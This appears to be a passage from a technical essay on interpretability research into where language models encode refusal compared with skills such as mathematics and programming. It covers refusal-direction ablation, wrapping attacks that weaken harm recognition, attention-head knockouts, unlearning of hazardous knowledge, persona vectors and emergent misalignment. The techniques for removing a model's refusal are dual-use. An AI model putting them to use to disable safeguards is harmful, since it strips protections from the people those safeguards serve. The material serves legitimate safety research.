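Recognizing harm may well take a large, distributed computation that produces a compact result. To tell that a request for a certain mixture of chemicals is harmful, a model has to draw on chemistry, what people do with such mixtures and the wording of the request. Refusal needs only something close to a yes or a no from this computation. Refusal can fail before or after the model reaches that answer. Weng and colleagues found that wrapping harmful requests inside other tasks weakened the recognition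 signal, while two other attacks left more of the signal in place but still produced little refusal writing.

### Models that reason before answering

A chat model that answers immediately has to decide whether to refuse before its first word, but a reasoning model can decide before or at any point during its chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by generating five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. In all four of their models, answers from the same chain agreed much more often than answers from different chains for the same prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain of thought almost completely determined whether the model refused.

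For some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning was enough to determine whether one smaller model, trained on another model's reasoning, would comply. The researchers fixed that sentence and let the model continue 15 times. On a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when the opening described the model as trying to work out how someone might do it, and 0.00 when the opening noted that someone was asking how to do it. The researchers had picked these prompts because different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, so most requests are presumably less sensitive to the opening sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome on such prompts settled more gradually.

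The refusal signal doesn't seem to build up during reasoning. In six reasoning models, Weng and colleagues found that MLP layers wrote only a weak refusal signal a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the chain of thought, then a much stronger one just before the answer. Harmfulness remained detectable throughout. The measure is biased towards this result because it is based on words that begin a refusal, which a model isn't about to produce in the middle of its reasoning. Even so, the two studies are consistent if the reasoning text carries much of the decision until the answer starts.

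This would help explain why ablation works less reliably in reasoning models. Once a model has concluded "this is disallowed" in its chain of thought, that text stays in its context and may lead it to refuse even with the direction ablated.

### Attention, MLPs and layers

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights that carry refusal by transplanting weights from safety-trained models into otherwise similar models without that training. They used two pairs of models and tested each hybrid on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. The table shows how many of 30 harmful prompts the hybrids refused on each of three benchmarks.

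| Weights transplanted | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |

MLP weights clearly transferred more refusal than attention weights, which is not very surprising because these models have several times as many of them. In the first pair, MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. The hybrid with all the MLP weights refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts, and the one with attention weights refused none.

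The researchers then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added the blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusal most. They ran this search six times, once for each combination of model pair and benchmark, and layers 8–11 (of 28 or 32, depending on the model) came first every time. In five of the six searches, adding a further block sometimes reduced refusal, and some partial transplants worked better than transplanting every MLP. The blocks' effects therefore don't simply add up, and the consistent first choice doesn't mean that refusal is located in layers 8–11.

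This need not conflict with the finding by Weng and colleagues that MLPs write refusal near the end of the network. A transplant shows which weight changes matter most, while their method shows where in the network refusal words become more likely than the alternatives. A change in the middle layers could strengthen a signal that later layers then turn into words.

Weng and colleagues tested such a chain of influence by running harmless prompts through a model while replacing the output of several attention layers with the output those layers had produced on harmful prompts. In Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, refusals rose from 11 to 39 out of 100. When the researchers also restored the original output of a few later MLPs, refusals fell to 14. In Gemma 4 12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58, then fell to 16. The swap barely changed refusals in Qwen3.5-9B or in any of the models that reasoned first.

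The control experiment gives better evidence of how widely refusal is distributed. The researchers restored a random set of MLPs from the layers after the swap, instead of the same number of chosen ones. Restoring the random sets removed 30–84% of the swap's effect on the refusal measure, compared with 64–87% for the chosen sets. Some later MLPs clearly matter more than others, but no particular small set is indispensable.

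In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the most effective layer's direction throughout the network stops nearly all refusals of harmful requests. Ablating each layer's own direction at that layer works equally well, and it still works when the layer that supplied the most effective direction is left out. Refusal can therefore be blocked at more than one layer, but this does not show that many layers produce it independently, because whatever the omitted layer writes stays in the residual stream, where the next layer's ablation can remove it.

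These results are compatible with a single effective direction because of the way the residual stream adds things up. Let x₀ be a token's vector at the start, and let aₗ and mₗ be what attention and the MLP add in layer l. At any later point, the component along r̂ is

r̂ᵀx = r̂ᵀx₀ + Σₗ r̂ᵀaₗ + Σₗ r̂ᵀmₗ,

where the sums run over the layers so far. Dozens of terms can contribute, some of them negative. As in the earlier example of 50 heads and neurons, removing one term may leave enough for a refusal, while ablating r̂ sets the total to zero. This may be why Arditi and colleagues got only a rough outline when they searched for a refusal circuit, yet succeeded when they searched for a direction.

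## How far capabilities are spread through the network

To write an exploit, a model has to understand code, reason about program state (the values the program holds in memory at each step) and know how the surrounding system behaves. Ordinary programming draws on the same abilities. Tracking down a crash takes all three, and someone who patches a security flaw has to understand it about as well as an attacker would.

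Writing exploits draws on several abilities, most of which a model also uses for other tasks. If a model uses the same components to read code whatever the purpose, removing them would stop it from writing exploits but also from programming. A developer who wanted to remove only the dangerous skill would have to find what is specific to exploits, which might be some specialist knowledge and a way of combining the other abilities.

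### Shared representations

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons why harmless and hazardous uses of technical knowledge would share a model's internal representations. First, both uses involve the same vocabulary, such as system calls, chemical equations and genetic sequences, so a model that learns to predict the next token will represent them similarly. Second, early and middle layers build general concepts, and the two uses diverge mostly in later layers. Third, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so each neuron or head serves several concepts, and changing it to alter one disturbs the others.

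All three reasons are plausible, but Ronchetti asserts them, with references to earlier work, and measures something else: how much of the activation space harmless technical questions take up. Let h be the activation of one token at some layer, and average the matrix hhᵀ over all N tokens in the questions:

K = (1/N) Σ hhᵀ

Each eigenvector of K is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the average squared component of the activations along that direction. Ronchetti added up the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and counted how many directions it took to reach 95% of the total.

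In four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, the activations for 500 harmless questions occupied between 61 and 867 of the residual stream's 2,048 or 2,560 dimensions, depending on the model and layer. The average was 27% of the dimensions, and reaching 99% of the total took 59%. The activations that attention heads pass to their output matrix were more compact. For 100 questions, they occupied 11.7% of the available dimensions in the first quarter of the layers and 8.0% in the last quarter.

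Hundreds of directions is a lot more than one, but these figures don't give the size of a skill, since the same activations also carry grammar and common words. They don't show that hazardous uses share the space, either. For that, one would need to know how much of a hazardous activation h lies within the harmless directions:

‖Vᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²,

where the columns of V are those directions. A value near 1 would mean that the two uses overlap almost completely. Ronchetti doesn't report this quantity, and describes the closeness of paired harmless and hazardous questions as a qualitative judgment about their wording.

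More indirect evidence comes from attempts to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from the same models while protecting the harmless directions. Ronchetti tested the edited models on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The largest drop was in IBM's Granite-4.2-3B, whose score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. In every configuration where the hazardous score dropped substantially, the general score dropped too, as one would expect if hazardous and general knowledge share representations. The edited models still answered nearly all harmless technical questions, but the test counted any compliant answer as a success, even if it was wrong.

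One of these edits targeted hazardous knowledge in Qwen3.5-4B but mostly changed the model's disposition to comply with hazardous requests. The score on hazardous knowledge fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, while compliance fell from 22.5% to 3.9%.

### Knocking out attention heads

The best evidence that skills are localized comes from an ICML paper, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched six Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, for small sets of attention heads that particular skills depend on. They disabled heads by setting their output to zero.

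Testing heads one at a time is slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, and a greedy search, which removes the most damaging head, tests all the others again and repeats until it has five, takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead knocked out about 20 heads at once and measured the model's accuracy on 100 mathematics problems. They did this 100 times with different random sets, balanced so that each head was missing about twice. They then modeled the accuracy yᵢ in run i as

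yᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ + noise,

where β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model, Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was missing in that run and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the effect of losing head j.

This leaves 1,024 unknown effects and only 100 measurements, so countless solutions fit equally well. Sparse regression chooses one by minimizing

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|,

where n is the number of runs. The first term penalizes errors in predicting the accuracies. The second, whose weight λ the researchers choose, penalizes every non-zero effect, so most of the estimates end up at exactly zero. The method works if few heads matter and if their effects roughly add up. Because it assumes sparsity, its output can't be evidence of sparsity. The evidence comes from the next step, in which the researchers removed the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects and ran the full benchmark.

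The table shows percentage scores before and after removing five heads. The general score averages four benchmarks of common sense, reading comprehension, science and general knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Change in general score | MBPP (short programs) | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 → 10.1 | −1.0 | 32.2 → 25.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 → 24.8 | −1.3 | 46.2 → 35.8 | −1.0 |
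| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 → 37.8 | −1.0 | 58.4 → 46.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 → 31.9 | −0.7 | 53.6 → 4.6 | −1.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 → 22.1 | −1.0 | 37.6 → 2.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 → 22.5 | −0.2 | 36.0 → 0.0 | −2.2 |

Removing five of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads lowered its GSM8K score by 40.6 points but its general score by only 1.0. Its programming score fell by 11.7 points, while Qwen-2.5-3B's fell by 49.0. The two larger Qwen models practically stopped solving the programming problems. These results challenge the view that removing a small part of a network can't disable a skill.

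The choice of heads clearly matters, because removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by an average of only 6.0 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MBPP. Removing the heads chosen by greedy search lowered scores by 55.4 and 20.0 points, more than removing those chosen by regression, so the table probably understates how much removing five heads can lower scores. Setting a head's output to zero can also harm a model by giving later layers inputs they never normally receive. Bair and colleagues therefore replaced the output with its average value, which reduces this problem, and still found a drop of 36.3 points on GSM8K.

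A few attention heads account for most of the loss in mathematical ability when heads are removed. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single head lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5% to 50.4%, and removing five lowered it to 30.1%. Each further removal had a smaller effect. No single head mattered as much for programming in the same model, where removing the first head lowered the score by 1.4 points and removing all five lowered it by 16.0.

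Removing certain other heads damages almost every ability. Knocking out one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its mathematics score by 81 points, its programming score by 63 and its general score by 38. The model then answered every MBPP problem with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. Bair and colleagues found such "universal heads" in five of the six models and left them off their lists of task-specific heads, which partly explains why removing the task-specific heads lowered general scores so little.

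Hazardous knowledge was much harder to localize. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing five heads lowered WMDP scores by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity, and none of the search methods achieved a large drop. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a single head lowered all three scores and the MMLU score to about the level of guessing, but barely affected mathematics or programming. The head seems to handle a multiple-choice question format, and a developer who checked only WMDP might have concluded that it held the dangerous knowledge. Ronchetti's result for Granite could have a similar explanation, since both scores that fell come from multiple-choice tests.

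The programming results are harder to interpret than the mathematics ones. Four versions of the search on Llama-3.1-8B found 16 different heads in total, and only one head appeared on all four lists. Disabling any of many different sets of five heads evidently does some damage to programming in this model, which suggests that the skill has many weak points instead of a single location. The damage also doesn't always carry over fully from one programming benchmark to another. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the selected heads lowered the MBPP score by 10.4 points but the HumanEval score by only 4.0.

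The Qwen results are more dramatic, but Bair and colleagues report only MBPP scores for those models after removing coding heads. A program either passes its tests or fails, so a knockout that caused one recurring mistake, such as badly formatted code, could reduce the score to zero even if most of the skill remained. In the four general benchmarks, the model chooses between given answers, so these scores might not reveal damage to long written answers in general.

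### Damaging a skill, removing it and finding all of it

If removing attention heads causes a large drop in a score, the skill depends on those heads but isn't necessarily contained in them. Two heads in Llama-3.1-8B account for a drop of 35 points on GSM8K. Bair and colleagues note that earlier research had identified both heads, and that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. A model that can't fetch the numbers will get the answer wrong even if the rest of the network can add well.

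Bair and colleagues describe the heads they identified as necessary but not sufficient. In preliminary experiments, the models performed poorly when they kept the heads for a task and knocked out most of the others, so critical processing for the skill must also happen elsewhere in the network.

People often confuse damaging a skill, removing it, and finding all of it. A knockout damages a skill if the model's score drops. It removes the skill only if no prompt or light training brings it back. Bair and colleagues didn't test this, and skills often return after attempts at unlearning. Researchers have found all of a skill only if the parts they identified can do the task without the rest of the network.

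For some very narrow skills, researchers have found nearly everything. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the circuits behind ten simple tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The researchers ran the model on this phrase but gave every connection outside the candidate circuit the value it would have had for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still preferred a plural verb, the circuit was enough to make the choice. They measured its success as

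F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the score of the intact model, m_∅ is its score when every connection has the value for the contrasting phrase, and m_C is its score when only the circuit has the right values. A circuit that does nothing gets 0 and one that does everything gets 1.

Hanna and colleagues enlarged each circuit until F reached 0.85. On average, this took 0.71% of the model's connections for verb agreement and 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects. In a typical pair of circuits for different tasks, only 11% of the connections used by either circuit were used by both.

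These tasks are far simpler than programming, because each requires choosing only one word. The method also captures only what differs between two similar inputs. Both phrases about the cabinet need a verb next, so whatever causes the model to produce a verb can lie outside the circuit. Writing a program involves hundreds of choices that depend on each other, and a circuit that covered them all could be much larger.

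Hanna and colleagues also warn that a knockout can harm performance without removing every relevant part. For example, removing five heads may be enough to break a skill that depends on hundreds.

### Neurons, weights and channels

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove programming ability from older models by deleting individual neurons. They gave each neuron n the score

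Score(n) = I(code, n) / (I(text, n) + ε),

where I is the neuron's average absolute activation on a type of text and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated and repeated. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, reducing accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on other text by about 20%. Limiting the loss on other text to 5% limited the loss on code to about 35%. Accuracy here means predicting the next token, so the test didn't show whether the models could write working programs, and the researchers didn't test how easily retraining would restore the skill.

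As Pochinkov and Schoots removed more neurons, accuracy on code declined fairly steadily, and no small group of neurons caused a sudden collapse when removed. They also found that Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. Separating exploits from ordinary programming is a similar problem to separating Python from other languages, and would probably be at least as hard.

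A year earlier, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, had obtained a much more localized result by transplanting weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then built a hybrid of the fine-tuned and original models:

θ = γ ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_original

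Here θ is all of a model's weights and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask γ has a 1 for each weight taken from the fine-tuned model and a 0 for each weight taken from the original. Masks that selected only 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned performance.

However, those few weights worked only inside the original model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the unselected weights to zero, even a mask that kept 90% of the weights captured none of the skill. The transplanted weights most likely adapted abilities that pretraining had already supplied. The result also depended on the training algorithm. With AdamW, which is commonly used for language models, no small mask worked well unless the researchers had penalized changes to the weights during fine-tuning. A small change to the weights can therefore bring out a skill that the weights as a whole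 support, and the size of the change does not measure the skill.

More recently, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* that different abilities have largely separate channels, the individual numbers that a weight matrix outputs. They gave the same problems to a general Qwen model and its mathematics version, each with 7 billion parameters, and selected the 1% of channels that differed most between the two.

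Their results support this for languages but barely for subjects. English mathematics and Arabic mathematics share 25% of their channels, compared with 1% for random selections. But mathematics and science share 68% in English and 81% in Arabic. If two school subjects overlap this much, exploit writing is unlikely to have channels separate from the rest of programming.

Jin and colleagues also copied the weights for the science channels from the general model into the mathematics model, which had become worse at science. Accuracy across nine languages on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, rose from 12.3% to 16.0%, still well below the general model's 25.5%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the mathematics model must often have failed to give a valid answer. The transfer may have made valid answers more common rather than restoring the model's ability in science.

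### Heads that a task does better without

Removing heads can also improve a skill. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for up to three heads whose removal would raise a model's score. They chose the heads using one set of problems and measured the effect on another. Scores rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, improved from 70.4% to 83.5% in arithmetic, and Llama-3.2-3B improved from 47.8% to 53.0% on MBPP.

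The researchers use a toy model to explain how training could produce such heads. The model learns two tasks that both include an input U, which is either 1 or −1. The correct answer doesn't depend on U in the first task and includes the term aU in the second. If the model must give U the same weight t in both, U contributes an average squared error of t² to the first task and (a − t)² to the second. Equal training on both leads to t = a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 in each.

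Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training concentrates this compromise in a particular head. Removing the head sets t to 0, which eliminates the error in the first task and raises it to a² in the second. They offer this as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains the gains in real models.

If something similar happens in language models, a programming score depends both on heads that help with programming and on heads that serve other tasks and interfere with it. Removing a head would then measure its net contribution to one benchmark, but wouldn't show what the head does or where the skill is.

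### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Even a developer who knows where a model stores something might not know which weights to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with single facts, such as the city where a landmark stands. Researchers had been locating facts by causal tracing. They scrambled the landmark's name in the model's input, restored the original activations at one layer, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. The layers where restoration helped most appeared to store the fact, so editing methods changed the MLP weights in those layers.

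Hase and colleagues found no correlation between the tracing results and the success of edits at different layers. They could change a fact by editing weights far from where tracing had located it. This is possible partly because an edit in one layer can override what another layer adds to the residual stream.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* points out that a successful edit at one location doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best one to edit, though people had often treated such success as confirmation that they had located something correctly. The same caution applies to refusal, since a cone of directions can control it. If skills resemble facts in this respect, it applies to them too, and the heads whose removal most harms programming may not be the best place to remove programming.

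### What a fair comparison with refusal would require

The evidence for a single refusal direction comes from directional ablation, which removes one dimension from every activation, while the evidence for a few mathematics heads comes from knockouts, which remove everything a head writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head can write in up to 128 dimensions and five heads in up to 640, so the importance of these heads does not show whether a single direction could control mathematical ability.

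Although refusal sits in a single direction, it may depend on more components than mathematics does. Many MLPs contribute to the refusal direction, and no small set of them seems indispensable, whereas two attention heads account for much of a model's score in school mathematics.

A fair comparison would remove one, two, five or more directions, and separately the same numbers of heads, from the same models and measure the effect on both refusal and a narrow skill. The search for what to remove would have to be equally thorough for refusal and for the skill. Arditi and colleagues kept the best of many candidate directions for refusal, so failing to find a programming direction in a single untuned attempt would be weak evidence that none exists.

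The researchers would need to measure side effects on closely related behaviour, including ordinary programming when the target is exploit writing and declining for other reasons when the target is refusal. They would also have to account for breaking a skill being easier than redirecting a model, since one wrong line can ruin a program, while a model that has stopped refusing still has to produce a coherent answer.

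None of the studies described here tests both refusal and a capability with the same method. Bair and colleagues applied one method to mathematics, programming, rhyming and swearing, but not to refusal, though they cite other researchers' work on heads and neurons involved in safety. Zong and colleagues transplanted weights to find what carries refusal, but didn't do the same for a skill.

Swearing is the closest of the four tasks to a disposition. The test counted the swear words in a model's responses to 12 prompts, such as a request for words to filter out of blog comments. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one head cut the count by 82%, while removing one head cut the programming score by only 1.4 points. This would be expected if dispositions were controlled by fewer components than skills are. But six of the 12 prompts were also used to find the heads, and in Qwen-2.5-14B, removing five heads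 cut the count by an average of 33%, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The count would also fall whether a model had lost the words or was declining to use them.

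## Why a yes-or-no choice may need fewer dimensions than a skill

Some of the contrast between refusal and skills probably reflects how models work. Refusal depends on distinguishing two kinds of request, and the model's average activations for two kinds of request always differ along a single line. Refusing is also a choice between responses the model can already write, whereas a skill has to supply the content. But people demand much less evidence that they have removed a disposition, such as refusal, than that they have removed a skill, which makes refusal look simpler by comparison.

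### Two averages differ along one line

The mathematical argument starts from the premise that a model refuses because it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the toy model from the beginning, the mean activation was (4, 3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, −1, 1) on harmless ones, with components of 4.8 and −0.2 along r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablating r̂ removes those components:

(4, 3, 1) − 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.12, −0.84, 1)

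(1, −1, 1) + 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.12, −0.84, 1)

The two means are now the same. This works in any number of dimensions, because the difference between the means lies entirely along r̂.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved what follows when the means are equal. Suppose a linear readout b + wᵀx tries to predict the class z (harmful or harmless) from an activation x. Let μ_z be the mean activation of class z. For any convex measure of error ℓ, which includes the usual measures of prediction error,

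E[ℓ(b + wᵀx, z)] ≥ E[ℓ(b + wᵀμ_z, z)].

On average, the readout does no better than it would if every request had exactly the mean activation of its class. If both classes have the same mean, the readout would give every request the same output in that case, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

The result extends to more than two classes. With k classes, subtracting the first class's mean from each of the others gives k − 1 vectors, so removing at most k − 1 dimensions makes all the means equal. This requires removing one dimension for a yes-or-no distinction and at most 17 for a distinction between 18 parts of speech.

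This argument does not by itself explain why refusal sits in a single direction, because it applies to any two sets of text, including code and prose. Ablating the difference between the mean activations for code and prose would prevent a linear readout at that layer from distinguishing them, but there is no reason to expect the model to stop programming, since it may not need that label to write code.

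The guarantee holds only at the layer and token position where the researchers calculated the means. Belrose and colleagues point out that an edit at one layer changes the activations at later ones, so they recalculate the edit for each layer in turn. Arditi and colleagues used one direction at every layer, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work.

Some parts of a model that read the residual stream are nonlinear. Suppose a readout gives every harmless request a score of 0, three-quarters of harmful requests a score of 1, and the remaining harmful requests a score of −3. Both classes average 0, but a neuron that activates only above 0.5 would respond to three-quarters of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can rank one class above the other more often than chance even when their means are equal.

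Removing a few dimensions can make a language model much worse at predicting text. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several models, removing at most 17 of thousands of dimensions. LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. Pythia 12B's error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 from guessing based only on how common each token is.

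Those figures come from a method designed to change the activations as little as possible. A cruder method, which amounts to directional ablation when there are two classes, raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24. Some side effects of ablating a refusal direction may therefore come from the way researchers remove it.

The mathematics explains why one direction can be enough to hide a distinction between two classes. Experiments also show that, for refusal, hiding the distinction changes the model's behaviour and leaves almost everything else alone, which needs a different explanation.

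### Choosing a response and producing one

A more promising explanation is that refusal only selects between responses the model can already produce. The edited Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal when asked to, and the original model evidently contained the information needed to answer many of the requests it refused. If both responses are available, a single number can signal which one to give.

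A skill requires the model to produce the content itself. In a 200-token program, each token depends on the task and on the tokens before it. A steering vector is the same for every task, so it can't specify which line the model should write next.

An experiment that strengthened refusal illustrates how little a choice may require. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, permanently edited every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

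W' = W + αr̂w̄ᵀ

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. For an input u, the new matrix outputs Wu + α(w̄ᵀu)r̂, which is the old output plus a multiple of the refusal direction. The added matrix has rank one, so its outputs all lie along a single direction.

The edit increased refusal of harmful requests in all nine safety-trained models tested, including Yi-6B, where it rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points. The side effects were largest in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose compliance with harmless instructions fell from 98.6% to 91.4%. The edit also restored refusals in models that other developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. As in the 2024 experiments, none of the benchmarks required the models to write a program.

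One might try to turn the difference between choosing and producing into a count of dimensions. Refusal has two outcomes, so it needs one dimension, while a skill with thousands of possible outputs would need thousands. This doesn't follow, because k − 1 is only an upper limit. A model could represent k answers as evenly spaced points on a circle, like the hours on a clock, with answer j at

(cos(2πj/k), sin(2πj/k)).

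A model could represent k possible answers as evenly spaced points on a unit circle. To read off the answer, it would take the dot product of the current point with each of the k points. If the right answer is j, answer i scores cos(2π(i − j)/k), which is highest when i = j. Two dimensions are enough for any number of answers, and removing both would make the answers indistinguishable.

With 12 answers on the circle, the right one scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.87. With 1,000 answers, the nearest wrong ones score 0.99998, so a little noise in the activations would cause mistakes. The circle also stores only one answer at a time, whereas a model writing a program has to keep track of variable names, types, open brackets and the program's purpose all at once, and mostly independently of each other. This is a good reason to expect programming to need many dimensions, but it doesn't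 prove that it does or show how many of those dimensions are specific to programming.

Refusal can also involve both choosing and producing, since a model that explains why it won't help has to produce the explanation. Joad and colleagues found that different refusal directions led Gemma to give different reasons, so a single direction more clearly controls whether the model declines than what it says when it does.

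### Different standards of success

Post-training teaches a model to answer most requests, so when an edit removes refusal, the model falls back on answering. Researchers count the edit as a success once the model complies with ordinary requests. They don't usually test whether another prompt, or a little training, would make it refuse again.

People who try to remove refusal need only one reliable way of making the model comply. Removing a skill is a much harder test, because it succeeds only if no prompt, steering vector or light training brings the skill back.

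Removing refusal and removing a skill are judged by different standards, and swapping them would change the conclusions considerably. A skill must stay away under every prompt to count as removed. Ablating refusal in Llama-2 7B would fail that test, because the model still did not comply with most harmful requests when given its default system prompt. For refusal, a collapse on ordinary prompts is enough if other scores stay intact. Qwen-2.5-14B would then count as having lost a skill, since it stopped solving short programming problems after five attention heads were removed and its general score barely fell.

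I doubt that unequal tests explain the whole contrast, though. Five attention heads can write in hundreds of dimensions, and even under the lenient standard, nobody has reported a single direction whose removal stops a model from programming but spares its other abilities, although few people seem to have looked very hard. Models also have another well-trained response to fall back on when they stop refusing, but nothing comparable when they can't program, and that difference is in the models themselves, not the tests.

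### A single direction for reasoning

If one direction controlled a capability, that would be a counterexample to the claim that dispositions need few directions and capabilities need many. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems, from its title, to report such a case.

The researchers collected questions that require reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and questions that require recall, such as the capital of a country. The MMLU-Pro test mixes both kinds, so they had GPT-4o score how much reasoning each question needed and split the questions by score. They then subtracted the mean activation on recall questions from the mean on reasoning questions, the same method used to find a refusal direction.

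The resulting direction is fairly general. In Llama-3 8B, it separated reasoning questions from recall questions across subjects and in both English and Chinese, and the component along it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's scores. Programming problems fell near the boundary, which Hong and colleagues take to mean that programming needs both reasoning and recall.

To test whether the direction affects performance, they steered four pretrained models towards the reasoning end on reasoning questions and towards the recall end on recall questions. They tuned the steering strength on separate validation questions. The table shows percentage scores before and after steering.

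| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

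Most of these gains are small compared with the effect of ablating a refusal direction. The largest gains are all on MMLU-Pro. Gemma gained 12.6 and 15.5 points on the two halves of that test but only 1.1 and 1.6 on the other two tests in the table, so something specific to MMLU-Pro may have contributed.

Steering the models the other way is a better test of whether they rely on the direction. It lowered their scores on GSM8K less than on GSM-Symbolic, which uses the same problems with different numbers. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized some of the original problems, which fits the idea of a balance between two ways of answering. But the main results all come from steering, so they don't show that ablating the direction would leave a model unable to reason. Refusal is called "mediated by a single direction" because ablating that direction leaves a model unable to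 refuse.

It is also easy to find a direction that separates two such sets of questions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) repeated that part of the work on Qwen3-0.6B with 400 questions of similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, and a classifier using all 1,024 dimensions did no better. But a classifier given only the words in each question got 96% right, so the direction could largely reflect the different vocabularies of mathematics and trivia.

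Nabi then compared the model with a version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. One direction still separated the questions almost perfectly in that version, but its cosine similarity to the original direction averaged only 0.45 across layers. That is far above chance in 1,024 dimensions, but low enough that a direction found before training could be a poor guide to the model afterwards.

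Hong and colleagues have found a direction that influences how much a model reasons, and perhaps how well. With the vector, a model got 63.5% instead of 61.9% on school mathematics. It probably already knew how to solve a few more problems, and the vector made it more inclined to approach them the right way rather than teaching it new mathematics.

### Other dispositions

The generalization could also fail if dispositions other than refusal turned out to need many directions. The best-studied examples are personality traits. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews work on "persona vectors", which researchers compute by comparing a model's activations when it is prompted to show a trait with its activations when it is prompted to suppress that trait. Adding the vector for "evil" makes a model express malicious views on many subjects, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

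Beckmann and Butlin call these vectors gateway features. They argue that a single vector can't plausibly contain malicious opinions about medicine, politics and dinner guests, so the model must already be able to produce them, and the vector makes them accessible. The same explanation applies to refusal, except that the refusal vector makes one response accessible instead of many.

The argument draws on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for its source in Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, first after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and then after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since the words of the response were identical, the difference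 in activations reflected only how the model represented the speaker. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four dimensions that captured most of this difference, out of 5,120, and these overlapped heavily between subjects.

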